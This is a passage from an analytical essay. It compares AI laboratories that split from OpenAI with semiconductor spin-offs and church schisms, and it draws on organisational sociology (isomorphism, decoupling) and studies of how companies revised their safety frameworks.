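Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when its biological tests showed neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, even though the same uncertainty could have been an argument for keeping the promise. This suggests that unclear evidence doesn't necessarily preserve a disagreement, although it does in a simple calculation based on Klepper and Thompson's model. If the facts don't decide the question, the outcome may depend on how much a lab must give up to hold its position.

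Reunion also depends on whether the parent concedes. The Church of Scotland gave up patronage in 1874, but the main reunion came 55 years later, after a second concession, over the state's authority. The American Methodists gave way on both of the Free Methodists' original complaints, but the Free Methodists stayed out. By the time a parent gives way, the breakaway has its own staff, buildings and reasons to exist. Concession seems necessary for a breakaway to return as a whole, at least if it left on principle, but it is clearly not enough.

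OpenAI could make some of the changes Anthropic's founders wanted, and it published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did. But it can hardly resolve their complaint about its leaders while Altman runs it. So the two companies could end up working in much the same way and still have no prospect of reuniting.

A new body faces more pressure to conform when it needs the same customers and investors as its parent. Linear Technology and Cypress sold chips their parents did not want to make, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell to many of the same companies and prepared their share sales with some of the same banks. Safe Superintelligence needs investors but no customers yet, and its methods differ most from OpenAI's. But competition for the same people can deepen a division, as it did between the Free Church and the Church of Scotland after 1874.

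Growth brings in people who took no part in the original quarrel, which may weaken a group's commitment to its founding position. The Methodists grew enormously and became less strict, while the Orthodox Presbyterians stayed small and strict. But growth did not have this effect on the Southern Baptists, who grew through most of the twentieth century and remained conservative, or on Intel, which outgrew Fairchild without copying its organisation. For AI laboratories it is hard to separate the effects of growth from those of dependence on investors, because a laboratory has to buy computing power before it can grow.

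### Where the comparisons break down

Chip firms could avoid competing directly with one another more easily than AI laboratories can. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, explains that competition can make organisations more alike, which sociologists call "isomorphism", or less alike. Firms become alike when they sell standardised products and have to compete on cost, but competition gives them a reason to specialise if they can find niches.

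The chip market had many niches. A customer who needed an amplifier had no use for a memory chip, and the two required different designs. Frontier laboratories compete to sell general models that write code, answer legal questions and summarise documents. They have some niches, such as Thinking Machines' downloadable models for businesses to adapt, and Anthropic concentrated early on business customers. But these are mostly differences in how companies sell a model, and a rival can copy them without inventing anything. The fact that chip firms stayed different for a long time is therefore a poor reason to expect that laboratories will.

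Chip makers also licensed the planar process from Fairchild and could study it openly. The AI laboratories keep much of how they train models secret, which should slow the spread of methods, although researchers who change employers take a good deal of knowledge with them.

Churches differ from laboratories in what they need to survive. Sutton and Chaves point out that a denomination has only two kinds of resources, members and money, and that a schism divides existing congregations between two denominations, leaving about as many congregations as before. When Amodei's group left OpenAI, it took about a dozen people and no computers, and had to raise money for everything else.

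A church with 30,000 committed members can keep its doctrine for generations because nothing it does requires it to be large. A laboratory that small relative to its rivals could do useful research but would no longer be a frontier laboratory. Strict rules also have different effects: a burdensome church rule drives away people who contribute little, whereas a laboratory's rule against releasing a model reduces revenue and may drive away the customers who pay the most.

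Clergy also have fewer places to go than AI researchers. Sutton and Chaves note that ministers' careers mostly stay within one denomination, which makes working for a disloyal congregation risky. AI researchers move between rival laboratories and back, sometimes within a year or two, which makes it easier both to leave on principle and to return.

The laboratories share suppliers that also invest in them, and this has no good parallel in either history. Klepper and Thompson's 13 chip spin-offs had varied backers. Venture capitalists financed five of them, Exxon financed Zilog, and the watch group SSIH and the office equipment maker Olivetti financed Intersil. The Church of Scotland did not pay for the Free Church's new buildings. By contrast, Nvidia has invested in both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and Microsoft in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, the company OpenAI's founders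 set out to counter, has put money into Anthropic, and its owner Alphabet has backed Safe Superintelligence.

Customers of the same supplier need not become alike. Beckert argues that a powerful organisation imposes its own model only if it has both an interest in doing so and the means. Colonial powers, for example, deliberately gave their colonies different institutions from those at home. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and several competing laboratories may buy more than one would. It has an obvious reason to want its customers to keep growing, and less reason to care about their safety policies. Its influence would then push laboratories toward similar demand for computing while leaving them free to differ on much else.

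### Copying within a field

A third explanation comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, and it doesn't depend on who left whom. In their 1983 article *The iron cage revisited* (reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), they asked why organisations of the same kind look so similar. They argued that once a set of organisations forms a recognised field, their leaders make them more alike even while trying to change them. They described three pressures that cause this. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that supply money. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions whose members learn the same standards.

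*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) gives the example of WNET, New York's public television station, which lost much of its government funding in the 1980s. WNET had many small, independent departments, but consultants advised it to reorganise from the top down, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster. Staff who change employers also spread the same arrangements from one organisation to the next.

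The theory applies only under certain conditions, which Powell (2023) summarises in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the article's history. Where competition is fierce and weeds out poor performers, this alone makes organisations in the same niche alike. Elsewhere, copying can explain the similarity if the organisations belong to a well-structured field and either face common rules, cannot easily tell what success is, or have to satisfy a profession.

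AI laboratories face both situations at once. Customers can compare two models in an afternoon, so competition explains most of the similarity between products. It is harder to measure whether a safety framework would prevent a catastrophe, because no framework has yet faced one. Copying should therefore be strongest in safety policy, and frameworks did spread quickly after Anthropic published the first. More than half of the companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025 did so that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

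The companies' safety policies differ more in content than in form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic at 49% and OpenAI at 35% on governance, against 25% for Microsoft and 21% for Amazon. These older companies have far more experience of corporate governance and have invested in one or both of the laboratories, but neither experience nor ownership ties have made the policies match. The study suggests that companies with less capable models may feel less outside pressure, and warns that published commitments may not reflect internal practice. Sociologists call such a gap decoupling. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes how an organisation may claim to have adapted to society's expectations while carrying on as before.

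*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments in the companies' policies through twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. They were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). Anthropic has published a marked-up text of every revision since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

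These figures need some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no other person coded them independently. Zhu also counted mixed changes as weakenings, which raises the 75%. The trend toward weakening is still clear, and Anthropic's loosening in February 2026 was part of it. The companies Zhu studied include Microsoft and Naver, neither of which was founded by people who left an AI laboratory on principle.

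The explanations lead to different predictions, so it should be possible to tell them apart. If founders carry a parent's habits with them, a splinter should resemble its parent most at the start, and should resemble it more than it does an unrelated company of the same age. Churches do inherit a great deal. In all 68 of Sutton and Chaves's schisms, the new denomination stayed in its parent's family, such as Methodist or Lutheran. If instead a group relaxes as a sect does, the change should start inside it, with newcomers and wealth, and should happen even without rivals. If organisations copy each other, unrelated companies should change at about the same time, often after a new law or a prominent example, and the parent should change as well as the splinter.

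The spread of frameworks to Naver and G42 suggests copying. The weakening of similar pledges at Google DeepMind and Meta does too, although competition would also produce it. In Niebuhr's account, a sect that relaxes its rules also loses some of its conviction. Anthropic does not fit this account very well, because Coxon described colleagues who still believed in the danger while they raced. However, Coxon was one employee and had just resigned in protest.

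Competition and copying are harder to separate as explanations for similar practices. The best evidence would come from practices that customers never see and that cost little, such as how a company arranges its safety committee. Competition gives companies no reason to match each other on these, so a close match would suggest copying. The effects of competition should appear in expensive practices, such as delaying a release.

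Beckert shows that each of the pressures in DiMaggio and Powell's theory can also make organisations differ. People may reject a model because it belongs to somebody else, as German lawmakers did in the early twentieth century when they denounced a British-style estate tax as foreign. Anthropic's advertising against OpenAI appeals to a similar wish to be different. *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, which pooled the results of many studies, found that social structure had only a weak influence on what organisations do. It also found that organisations performed better after adopting common templates, so it is hard to tell whether they were copying blindly or learning. Powell's own list of criticisms includes the theory's poor account of why some things never become standard.

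Sutton and Chaves tested whether denominations copy one another's splits. They expected a denomination to be more likely to split if others had split in the previous five years, but found no effect. Churches may still copy how other churches are organised.

### Arguing from a few chosen cases

People tend to pick analogies after they know roughly what they want to explain. Fairchild is famous because its descendants succeeded. Of the 91 spin-offs Klepper counted, 21 reached the top 20, and the other 70 rarely appear in comparisons with OpenAI. Church history is similarly biased toward bodies that grew or reunited, although most of the American sects Stark and Bainbridge counted stayed small. OpenAI's alumni have also founded many companies, but Anthropic gets the attention because it became a rival.

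The entries in the table also depend on a judgement about what each dispute was over. The Methodists kept their founders' position on ordination but gave up much of their position on how strictly Christians should live, which Wesley cared about for most of his life. OpenAI has kept closer to its founding purpose if that purpose was to counter Google than if it was to publish its research. Whoever fills in the table already knows how the older cases ended, and can easily choose the version of a dispute that makes the outcome look natural.

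Eleven cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together, and the cases are not independent. Intel came out of Fairchild, the Global Methodists descend from Wesley's movement, and three of the four laboratories came out of OpenAI. A peculiarity of OpenAI, such as the way Altman manages people, could therefore be mistaken for a general pattern among AI laboratories.

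Systematic counts are better evidence than famous stories, and their results are often less dramatic. Klepper's chip firms and Sutton and Chaves's 178 denominations include cases nobody would choose as an analogy. Both studies measure how often splits happen, and Klepper also measures how well the new firms did, but neither measures whether the new body grew more like the old one. Zhu's collection of framework versions comes closer, because researchers could in principle use it to compare companies that began in a quarrel with those that did not.

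Other comparisons, such as political parties, might have been better. Sutton and Chaves thought their account of schism would apply to political parties, trade unions and social movements, which depend on voluntary commitment as churches do. A party also has to compete with its rivals for the same voters and raise money from donors who expect something in return. Anthropic's position is closer to a party's than to that of a chip maker with its own niche or a small church with no need to grow.
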